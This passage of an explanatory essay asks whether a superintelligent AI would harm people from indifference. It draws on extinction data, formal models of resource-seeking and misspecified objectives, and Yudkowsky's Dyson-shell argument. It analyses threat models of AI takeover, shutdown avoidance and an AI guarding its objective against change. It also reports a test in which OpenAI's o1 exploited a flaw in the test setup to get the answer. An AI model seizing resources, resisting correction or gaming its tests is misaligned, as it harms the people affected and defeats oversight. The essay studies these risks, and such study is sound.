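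The exact weight makes little difference to the argument, because Hawking was talking about one anthill and Schmidhuber about all ants. Dam builders can flood many anthills without endangering ants as a whole, which live on every continent except Antarctica. People have probably reduced the number of ants without meaning to, since plantations generally have fewer ants than forests. But human projects have never covered all the land that ants live on.

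Whether humanity would be wiped out like a single anthill or survive like ants as a species depends on how much of the Earth a superintelligence wanted to use. Most people might hardly notice if it built a few power stations, but building over the whole planet would destroy every human settlement at once, and humans have nowhere else to live.

### What people wanted from the animals they killed

People have sometimes set out to exterminate a species, but usually to protect something else. Tasmania's government paid 2,184 bounties on thylacines, striped marsupial predators, between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in September 1936, 59 days after the government protected the species. American ranchers and government hunters likewise cleared wolves from almost all of the United States outside Alaska. Some of them surely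 came to hate wolves, but the bounties were meant to protect livestock. A child who burns ants with a magnifying glass for fun is closer to malice, but that kind of cruelty has not driven any species extinct.

An AI might see people as farmers saw the thylacine for as long as they could switch it off or build a rival.

Hunters have also wiped out animals they wanted more of. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, in 1741, and by about 1768 hunters had eaten the last of them. The hunters as a group would have gained by leaving enough animals to breed, but each crew did better by killing what it found. A single superintelligence might avoid this mistake, but several competing AIs could repeat it with anything they all wanted.

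Farmers keep the animals they use, but they also change them. Researchers at the University of Alberta raised a breed of chicken unchanged since 1957 alongside a commercial breed from 2005, on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the 2005 breed weighed 4.2. More than 25 billion chickens are now alive, so the species has done very well from being useful to humans, if population is the only measure. By a 2018 estimate, livestock outweigh all wild mammals about fourteen to one.

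People protect some animals because they care about them. The population of mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa grew from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Hunters killed the last wild Arabian oryx in 1972, but zoos had bred enough for conservationists to release some in Oman ten years later. Euronews' *La ballena sei y el orix árabe salen del peligro de extinción* (2026) reports that the oryx and the sei whale have both moved to a lower-risk category on the Red List, the main international register of threatened species.

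These are successes, but in each case people acted only when few animals were left. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century before most countries stopped hunting them commercially. Every species of great ape is still endangered or critically endangered, even though they are humans' closest living relatives. An AI that protected people in the same way might let most of them die before it acted.

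### What drives species to extinction

People do most of their damage to wildlife while trying to do something else. The standard ranking of the causes comes from work for IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses the state of nature. For this ranking, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes of loss. It then compared the causes in pairs to work out which usually did more damage.

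Changes in the use of land and sea, mainly for farming, ranked first among the causes of biodiversity loss. Direct exploitation, such as fishing, logging and hunting, ranked second and pollution third, ahead of climate change and invasive species. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against the overall order.

Newer studies rank the causes of extinction differently, partly because they measure different things. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes Kristen Saban and John Wiens's analysis of 912 species that died out in the past 500 years. The biggest cause was invasive species on islands, such as rats, pigs and goats that people had brought. Nearly two-thirds of the extinct species lived on islands, and almost a quarter of the island losses were in Hawaii, according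 to Butler Nature's *What a new analysis of extinction data tells us* (2025). Most threatened species today live on the mainland, where habitat loss is the main danger.

*Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* (Capdevila, O'Brien and Marconi, 2026) used records of 3,129 vertebrate populations to compare how fast animals decline under each threat. Populations facing disease, invasive species, pollution or climate change declined faster than those facing only habitat loss or exploitation. This is compatible with the IPBES ranking, because a threat that causes slower declines can still do the most damage overall if it affects enough populations.

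These studies show that most of the harm to other species is a side effect of what people do for other reasons. Farmers who clear a forest to grow soybeans aren't trying to kill its beetles, and the harm from pollution and climate change is also unintended. Exploitation is the main exception because hunters and fishers want the animals, though nets also catch many unwanted ones. Hatred of a species for its own sake explains almost none of the harm. None of the studies gives a percentage for indifference, and it would be misleading to estimate one from their rankings.

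But a side effect can come from negligence as well as indifference. In 1955 officials in Hawaii released a predatory snail from Florida to control another foreign snail that was eating crops. It also ate Hawaii's native snails and helped drive some of them extinct. The officials may well have cared about native wildlife but failed to check what the predator would eat. Most people would say they want wild animals to survive, so in many such cases people probably had a slight concern for the animals but didn't act on it. This is a reason to doubt that a slight concern for humans would be enough to make an AI spare them.

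### Whether unequal species usually coexist

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argues that pessimists have picked unusual cases, and that when one species is much more powerful than another, the result is usually cooperation, avoidance or indifference, and rarely extermination. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves scare off other predators, and the wolves catch more rodents near the monkeys. People protect bees because they pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Bees assessing the threat from humans 12,000 years ago would have been right that there was a risk but wrong to expect the worst.

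The author expects the same of a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. So greater ability alone is no reason to expect killing to become more common.

The figures support the claim that extinction has been the exception so far. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, have died out since 1500, which is 0.45% of the genera that specialists have assessed. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* reports that at least 351 mammal species have disappeared in the past 126,000 years, compared with about 5,700 alive today. Even if humans caused all of those extinctions, they would have wiped out about 6% of the total.

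A low average isn't very reassuring if humans resemble the species that did badly. Humans live on the land and use the water and energy that an AI would probably want first, whereas plankton and jellyfish live where people mostly don't want to. The animals that competed most directly with our ancestors were other humans. About 50,000 years ago there were at least four other kinds, including the Neanderthals, and all of them are gone. Most people outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, but few would count that as survival. Researchers still disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible for these extinctions.

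The argument about ability also leaves out scale. An indifferent agent pursues its projects without deciding whether to kill its neighbours or avoid them, and the projects get bigger as it becomes more capable. The forum author accepts that indifference has been disastrous for many rainforest species. Human activity has begun to affect even plankton, by warming the oceans and making them more acidic.

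Evidence from the past century supports both sides. Saban and Wiens found that extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about 100 years ago and then declined, even as people became far more powerful. Wiens thinks conservation is part of the reason. But a species can lose most of its members without going extinct. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* reports an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 in the vertebrate populations it tracks. Small and large populations of the same species count equally in that average, so it doesn't mean that the number of animals fell by 73%. About half of the populations were stable or growing.

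The author counts an outcome as catastrophic only if it threatens the whole group. People kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes, for example, without endangering mosquitoes as a group. By that standard, an AI that killed seven billion people and left a billion alive would have reached a non-catastrophic equilibrium with humanity.

### Ants that can't be hired and horses that could

Katja Grace (2023), in *We Don't Trade With Ants*, thinks people don't trade with ants because nobody can tell an ant what the job is or what it would get in return. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and people can't get that work by stealing from them. Grace is responding to the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants.

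Grace estimates what ants' cleaning work might be worth. An ant eats about two milligrams a day, so a million ants need two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip an animal carcass in a few weeks. If the carcass weighs 1.5 kilograms and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs that might fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. Paying the ants $5 a day would be cheaper than hiring a human cleaner.

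Humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate, but an AI could talk to people. Even people with no useful skills could agree to get out of the AI's way if they had somewhere to go, which might spare it the effort of killing them. Grace concedes that humans might eventually be less useful to AI than ants would be to humans if ants could understand us.

Horses are a better test than ants because people could direct them. For centuries they got food and shelter in return for work. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s, and growing their feed took about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Then tractors and trucks replaced them. A tractor uses no fuel when it is idle, and farmers who switched could plant their feed land with crops to sell. By 1960 only about three million horses and mules were left. This happened without any hostility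 toward the animals. Farmers mostly stopped breeding replacements, and they sold many of the old animals for slaughter, some of them for dog food.

Horses could follow instructions, but that didn't protect them once machines could do their work for less. Their instrumental value *I* fell while the cost *C* of keeping them stayed high.

The number of horses has since recovered to between six and seven million, about a quarter of the old peak. A few still work on ranches, but people keep most for riding, shows and racing. These horses depend on people's affection, or at least their hobbies, and people who like horses still don't want as many as there used to be. Congress also protected wild horses in 1971 as "living symbols" of the West's history. About 73,000 wild horses and burros now live on federal land, nearly three times as many as the government wants there, and it regularly rounds some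 up.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, humans can anticipate being replaced, and can bargain or pass laws while others still need their work. Those laws would help only as long as somebody could enforce them against the AI.

### Why people protect some species

If affection saved the remaining horses, a superintelligence might feel something similar for people. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the wish to preserve nature is an accident of human psychology, and that an AI would probably have strange desires of its own.

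They add that even a humanlike wish to preserve nature might not help, because people apply it so unevenly. Pandas have passionate defenders, but the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice, and many people would gladly see malaria-carrying mosquitoes go extinct. People might also want to alter the species they kept. Screwworm larvae, for example, eat the flesh of living animals, and with good enough technology people might redesign the flies to spare their victims the pain. An AI that found some human feelings just as objectionable might preserve humanity but remove loneliness or music.

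People do sometimes protect animals that have little charm, though they may not give up a large project to do so. In the 1970s a biologist found a small brown fish, the snail darter, in a Tennessee river where a nearly finished dam would destroy its habitat. The case was very close to Hawking's example of a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill. The Supreme Court stopped the dam in 1978 because the law protected endangered species whatever the cost, but Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the reservoir filled. Biologists had moved some of the fish to other rivers, where they did well enough to come off the endangered list in 2022.

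Efforts to protect other species often work. Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Assessing the scale of biodiversity collapse* cites a review of 665 comparisons in which conservation improved biodiversity or slowed its decline about two-thirds of the time. This is mildly encouraging about agents that have some concern for weaker species and act on it, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI would have that concern.

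### Where the comparison breaks down

People have selfish reasons to look after nature that an AI might lack. WWF estimates that about half of the world's economic output depends on nature in some way, and everyone needs food and breathable air. An AI running on solar panels would need neither, and it would need people only until machines could keep it running. People have destroyed a great deal of nature despite depending on it, which suggests that an AI that didn't need humans could treat them even worse.

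People find it easier to sympathize with animals that have faces and cry out in pain. Other mammals share these traits with humans because they inherited similar bodies and brains from common ancestors. An AI would have no such inherited resemblance to people, so it would lack this basis for sympathy. Even among relatives, human sympathy has not been enough to keep chimpanzees safe.

A lack of substitutes has protected some animals and endangered others. Farmers still keep cows because they have no cheaper way to make beef, but they gave up horses once they had tractors. For hunted animals, a good substitute can remove the reason to kill them. Vegetable oils made whale oil much less valuable, which made it easier for countries to stop whaling. An AI could probably find substitutes for almost anything people provide. This would help people if the AI were consuming them, but it is more likely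 to be employing them, so substitutes would remove their protection, as tractors did for horses.

The biggest difference is that people will design the AI, whereas gorillas had no influence on human values. Schmidhuber told The Hindu that AIs could learn values by demonstration, much as children do when their parents punish them for burning ants with a lens. If developers can teach values this way reliably, humanity's chances are much better than humans' treatment of animals suggests.

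Training an AI on human writing might not lead it to treat humans well. That writing includes a lot about kindness to animals, but also manuals on breeding chickens for human use. An AI that learned from it how to treat weaker species could find support for nearly everything people have done to animals, from guarding gorillas to flooding anthills. Developers would have to teach it to treat humans better than humans have usually treated other species.

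## Two mathematical models of harm without malice

Two papers use mathematics to work out when an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone would still harm people as a side effect of its projects, as human projects have harmed other species. The first is about an agent that gives no weight to the place where people live. The second is about an AI whose designer values many things but includes only some of them in the AI's objective.

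### An agent that values only one region

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wanted to give Omohundro's claims about resources a mathematical basis. They were also answering people who expected a powerful AI to ignore humanity. Frank Tipler, for example, had argued that resources are so abundant that such an AI would leave people alone.

Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state, such as "forest" or "covered in solar panels". At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are possible, and the actions can use up resources or produce more. Energy and matter count as resources, and so do technologies, such as the rockets an agent would need before it could act in a distant region. When the agent stops, the value of the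 outcome is the sum of the values it places on the final state *s* of each region:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ).

The agent always follows a plan that makes this total as large as possible. It is indifferent to a region that adds the same amount to the total whatever state the region ends up in. Its only reason to act there is to get resources to use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it borrows and produces some more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build but later repay it. The paper proves three results about cheap lunches:

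1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and a cheap lunch there fits in with its other plans, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then all of its best plans take resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

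Suppose the agent values only paperclips and has a factory in one region, while people live in another. It starts with 10 units of energy, and each unit makes one paperclip. It can use 2 units to cover the people's region with solar panels, which will produce 6 units. It makes 10 paperclips if it leaves the people alone and 10 − 2 + 6 = 14 if it builds the panels, so it builds them.

Now suppose the agent also values keeping the people's region as it is, at *v* paperclips. Leaving people alone is then worth 10 + *v*, and building the panels is still worth 14. The agent spares people only if *v* is more than 4. If *v* is 3, it cares about them but builds the panels anyway.

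People might try to trade with the agent instead. If they gave an indifferent agent 3 units of energy to stay away, it would make 13 paperclips, which is still fewer than the 14 it would make with the panels. But if people could resist well enough that the panels took 4 units of energy instead of 2, the agent would make only 12 paperclips with them and would do better to accept the offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude more generally that their agent trades with people as long as trade brings in more than force.

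The example also shows what is wrong with Tipler's argument. Suppose the factory starts with a million units of energy instead of 10. The panels still add four paperclips, so an indifferent agent still builds them, and *v* still has to be more than 4 to stop it. To show that the agent would stay away, someone would have to show that taking the energy uses more resources than it yields.

Abundance does help if extra paperclips matter less to an agent that already has many. Suppose the value of its paperclips grows with the square root of their number. The panels then add about 0.58 to that value if the agent starts with 10 units, but only 0.002 if it starts with a million. In the second case, a very slight concern for people would be enough to save them.

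Even an agent that values the people's region may not leave it as people want it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (used up). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases a unit of energy that the agent can use to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may value a 1 more in some regions than in others.

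Say the factory's region starts as 0000 and the people's region as 1010, and people want theirs to stay exactly like that. A 1 in the factory's region is worth one point to the agent, and a 1 in the people's region is worth *w* points. The best plan depends on *w*:

| Value of a 1 in the people's region (*w*) | People's region at the end | Factory's region at the end | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
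| Less than ½ | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between ½ and 1 | 1X1X | 111X | 3 + 2*w* |
| More than 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4*w* |

The people's region never stays as 1010. If the agent values the region very little, it burns everything there. If it values the region more, it keeps the 1s and burns the 0s, and if it values the region more still, it turns the 0s into 1s. In the paperclip example, a *v* above 4 was enough to keep the region intact because the agent happened to value it in the state that people had chosen. An agent that valued the region for some other reason would have a motive to rebuild it.

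### An objective that leaves out habitat

An AI's designer presumably cares about people but may fail to put everything that matters into its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that people value several things and always prefer more of each. These things compete for limited resources, so having less of one always makes room for a little more of another. Each has a minimum below which it can't fall. The AI's objective includes only some of these things, and the AI keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

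Under these assumptions, if the AI settles on a final state, everything the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If any of those things were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by trading a little of it for a little more of something the objective includes, so it wouldn't have stopped there.

On a hypothetical island of 100 square kilometres, people divide the land between farmland, housing and wildlife habitat. Their welfare is the sum of the square roots of the three areas, so an extra square kilometre adds the most welfare when it goes to the use with the least land. The AI's objective includes farmland and housing but not habitat.

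| Stage | Farmland | Housing | Habitat | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 16 | 80 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Early | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| Late | 45 | 45 | 10 | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| End | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI makes people better off, because they were short of farmland and housing and had plenty of habitat. Anyone who checked its work early on would probably be pleased. But it keeps converting habitat until none is left, and people end up worse off than they started. Most of the damage comes from losing the last 10 square kilometres.

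Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so they tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same thing happens whichever two of the four they choose.

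How bad the outcome gets depends on how far the things left out of the objective can fall. Habitat can't shrink below zero, so welfare on the island never falls below 14.1, but pollution can keep getting worse. If the objective leaves out the number of people alive, that number can fall to zero. The paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions under which an incomplete objective leads to unlimited harm. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must end in something either impossible or very bad, and at least one thing the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

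*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proves that if an AI's score for a plan never differs from people's own valuation by more than some amount ε, the plan it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one. On the island, people would lose at most one point of welfare if the objective was never wrong by more than 0.5. But this limit on the error has to hold for every possible plan, including extreme ones that nobody has tried. Leaving out habitat causes an error of anything from zero to 10 points, depending on how much habitat a plan keeps.

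The assumption that less of one thing always makes room for more of another is also strong. If the farms relied on wild bees, clearing the last of the habitat would reduce the harvest, so an AI seeking bigger harvests would keep some habitat. An AI that depended on human workers would likewise keep them alive until it had a substitute.

### Remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study one remedy, which is to make the AI keep everything its objective leaves out at its present level. On the island, the AI would have to keep 80 square kilometres of habitat. It could still divide the other 20 equally between farmland and housing, which would raise welfare from 14.9 to 15.3. Under this rule, any gain in the AI's score is a real gain for people. But the designers left things out because they couldn't list or measure them all, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult to make an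 AI protect things that nobody has listed.

They also consider checking on the AI at regular intervals. Each time, people can keep its objective, change it or switch the AI off. Checks alone aren't enough, because if the AI might destroy a huge amount of habitat for a tiny gain in farmland, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. So they also assume that the AI wastes nothing and takes habitat only to make room for something it is supposed to increase.

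People can then make steady progress by naming what they currently want more of. On the island, that is farmland and housing, so the original objective was right at first. It stops being right when all three areas reach about 33 square kilometres and welfare peaks at 17.3. If people switch the AI off at that point, they get the best outcome the island allows.

In theory, combining the two remedies guarantees the best outcome. At each check, people name what they most want more of and what they could most easily spare, and the AI holds everything else constant. It would start by trading habitat for farmland until each covered 42 square kilometres, with housing fixed at 16. At the next check people would ask for more housing, and further rounds would bring all three areas closer to equal.

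All this depends on the AI not changing the world faster than people can react, and not preventing them from changing its objective. A superintelligence might violate both conditions, because it could act very quickly and, if Omohundro is right, would have a reason to protect its existing objective.

### What a superintelligence with random desires would do

We can't tell from either model how likely anyone is to build an agent with the values it describes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow approaches that question by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are random. A separate random number determines how much she wants each way the world could turn out. Gallow doubts that training would produce random desires, but assumes them to see whether Sia would tend to seek survival and resources, as Bostrom's argument suggests.

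Given any two options with different results, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. If she has to choose between calculating more digits of pi and stopping to repurpose humanity's atoms, each choice has a 50% chance. When there are more than two options, some become more likely than others. Gallow finds that Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, and give her more choices later. These biases make such choices more likely but not certain. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, the chances are 38%, 33% and 29%.

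Gallow finds no bias towards survival or resources. Keeping Sia alive might even leave more to chance, because such a disruptive agent would make the future harder to predict. Gallow concludes that the biases "at best weakly support" the view that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

One reply is that Sia could be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans and still be very likely to take a particular first step. Suppose she has ten plans with equally predictable results. Nine begin with taking resources and then use them in different ways, and one leaves the resources alone. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it begins with taking resources. Gallow has answered that two biases have opposite effects on power-seeking plans, and that it is unclear which is stronger.

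The 90% also depends on Sia valuing the results of the nine plans differently. If she saw no difference between the results, the plans would count as one and the odds would be even again. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They showed that, in a certain sense, most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single dead end while staying switched on leads to many different states. Thorstad proposes adding a "Dreamland" with a huge number of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an AI could enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most AIs would go there. Either this is an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

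Christian Tarsney reaches a conclusion between Gallow's and Bostrom's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, since we can't always rank the agent's options by how much power they give it.

Even if Gallow is right, Sia might not be safe. Her random desires cover everything that could happen in the people's region, so she is almost never indifferent to it. People can live in only a small share of the states that a superintelligence could put the Earth in, so the state she happens to like best would probably not be one of them. Her situation is closer to the Bit Universe, where the agent cared about the people's region and rebuilt it.

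### Agents with several goals or modest ones

Thorstad also objects to the first model directly. He finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without caring about their welfare. The case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents, including some that do care about people, would permanently disempower humanity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. But they were answering people who denied that even an indifferent agent would treat humans badly, and the model shows why those people were wrong.

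Real agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad says he could use the money from a bank robbery, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. His other goals restrain him, as they do most humans, because some of them concern other people. An agent with a hundred goals unrelated to people would treat them no better than the paperclip maker does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also applies however many things the objective includes, as long as it leaves at least one out.

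Thorstad thinks designers could easily deal with the Bit Universe by placing a high value on the region where people live, so that the agent would bring resources into it. In the example above, a *w* of more than 1 would lead the agent to replace 1010 with 1111. But a high value protects people only if the agent values the same things about the region that they do, and the island example shows how an incomplete description of those things can go wrong.

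Thorstad replies that existing AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so a superintelligence would presumably know that people object to losing their habitat. It could estimate the chance that humans would judge an act catastrophic, and reject any act for which that chance was too high. Thorstad accepts that there is a lot to say in response. For example, an AI that searched through enough plans might find one that passed this test only because the AI had underestimated the chance. But he has a point that both models combine great skill at planning with a very crude way of choosing goals, and anyone who expects a real superintelligence to be like that has to explain why.

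An agent might also have a modest goal. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or invent new technology would delay the milk. Likewise, if the agent with the factory wanted exactly 10 paperclips, it could make them with the energy it already had, and the solar panels wouldn't help. The first theorem would still apply, though the second would not, so building the panels would remain one of its best plans, tied with leaving people alone. If the agent had even the slightest concern for people, leaving them alone would be the better plan.

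The usual reply, which Bostrom gave about the 32 paperclips, is that the agent could use spare resources to keep checking its work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn of a different problem, that an agent that accepts any good enough plan might build a second, more powerful AI to do the job, and that AI might not stop at good enough. They still think research on limiting how hard AI systems pursue their goals is promising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss such limits as a protection against badly chosen objectives. On the island, an AI that stopped at a score of 10 would leave people with a welfare of 17.1, compared with 14.1 if it raised the score as far as it could.

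### From an incentive to a forecast

A model can show that an agent would gain by harming people without showing that any real system will do it. Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis, published in October 2026, lists the kinds of evidence that are missing. The first concerns the system's policy, meaning how it chooses what to do. Developers may train an AI by rewarding it for high scores, but the resulting system doesn't necessarily try to maximise its score. To cause harm, the system would also have to be able to carry out a harmful plan, have an opportunity to do so, and face safeguards too weak to stop it.

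The model with the factory assumes most of this. Its agent finds the best possible plan, which would require knowing almost everything. The agent is also outside the world it acts on, so the model includes damage to the agent and attempts to switch it off only if someone adds them by hand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these limits but argue that a less perfect agent would probably take the same resources if it could work out how.

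Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of barriers between a badly chosen objective and the end of humanity. Designers might fail to give the AI suitable goals, but tests could reveal the problem before release. If the tests missed it, limits on the AI's access to networks and equipment could keep it from doing much damage. Regulators or the company could block the use of a dangerous system, and operators could shut it down if it began causing harm. Even after a global catastrophe, the survivors might recover. People live in so many different places and conditions that killing everyone would take more than destroying most institutions.

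The barriers offer much less protection if a single cause can defeat several of them. Suppose there are six, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all six fail together one time in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that something defeats all six at once, the overall risk is at least 1%, which is ten thousand times higher. These numbers are illustrative. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards may well share equipment, information or mistaken assumptions. A superintelligence that understood all six barriers could also be a common cause of failure.

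They recommend measuring the separate steps instead of estimating the chance of extinction directly. For example, researchers can test how often people detect a specified kind of dangerous behaviour in time, and how often they stop it after detecting it. The results apply to the systems and conditions tested, and methods that contain today's AI systems may not contain much more capable ones.

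## The price of leaving Earth its sunlight

The model with the factory and the solar panels used invented numbers. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculated a real figure for what an agent collecting all of the Sun's light would lose by letting the Earth keep its share. He was answering people who think the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave this planet alone.

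### A hole in the shell

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a shell that caught all its light. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes his calculation that Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at about the Earth's distance, would make a shell two or three metres thick. The shell would use the light and give off the energy as infrared radiation. Soares expects the Earth to freeze if an AI does this. A shell inside the Earth's orbit might keep the planet fairly warm if it gave off its heat evenly in all directions. But plants can't grow on infrared, so people would starve instead.

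To prevent this, the agent could leave a hole in the shell facing the Earth. By the time sunlight gets this far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², where *d* is the distance to the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of π*r*², where *r* is its radius. With both in kilometres, its share of the light is

π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6,371 ÷ 149,600,000)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the head of a French luxury goods company, for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which is the same fraction. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

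Yudkowsky concludes only that a low price is not a reason to buy something. He doesn't claim that Arnault is mean, or that a superintelligence couldn't care about people. If Arnault spent $77 on a biscuit, his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. The calculation shows that *C* is tiny, but an agent for which *F* and *I* are both zero still closes the hole.

An agent that did want people alive could sustain them on a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of that sunlight. Growing their food would take much more, since crops capture only around 1% of the light that falls on them, but plenty would be left over.

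Readers objected that Arnault does give money away, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put his donations at around $100 million. That is about 0.06% of his fortune, more than a million times the fraction of the Sun's light that Earth needs. A guess that someone so rich would give something to the less fortunate would therefore have been correct. But Arnault chose the causes himself, so nobody could have counted on receiving any of the money.

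Another commenter pointed out that giving $77 to everyone would take more money than Arnault has, whereas a superintelligence would have to spare only one Earth. The reply was that humans might not be the only ones asking. If every earlier generation of AI also wanted a planet, the requests could add up, and the superintelligence might see nothing special about ours. But humans would be special in having started the process, which makes an AI more likely to have some attitude toward them, though not necessarily a kind one.

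The argument also depends on the AI wanting all the light. Yudkowsky's simplest defence is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test's own setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer. Yudkowsky thinks training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent in this way. But a model could work very hard on a puzzle and still stop once it was solved, so persistence doesn't imply unlimited ambition. The commercial argument is better because it requires only one greedy AI that the others don't stop.

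### Hot dogs and comparative advantage

People might hope to buy their sunlight by working for it. Economists have known since David Ricardo, in the early nineteenth century, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
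| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours (18 on hot dogs and 8 on buns) and Sylvania works 50 (30 on hot dogs and 20 on buns). With trade, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns in 25 hours (9 on hot dogs and 16 on buns), Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours, and Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they wanted, and Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania five.

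The arithmetic is right. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Sylvania therefore has a comparative advantage in hot dogs, even though it makes them more slowly, and both countries gain by trading two buns for one hot dog.

Ricardo's result compares trade with no contact, not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land took one hour and saved three, a Freedonia that was indifferent to Sylvanians would do better to invade. Yudkowsky's historical example is the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, where the newcomers didn't necessarily gain more from the inhabitants' labour than from taking their land.

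Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people can earn enough to live on. Suppose an AI could do a person's job using one watt of power. It would never give the person more than one watt for the work, but the person needs 100 watts to stay alive. The person would starve despite still having a comparative advantage in something. As Yudkowsky says, the textbook calculation assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, and the replacement of horses by machines shows that it may not.

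Human labour may not stay valuable for long. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people's comparative advantage will be limited to a few shrinking areas, such as checking AI systems' work, and that they probably won't keep it even there in the long run. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* on their book's website, give the example of chess, where a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone.

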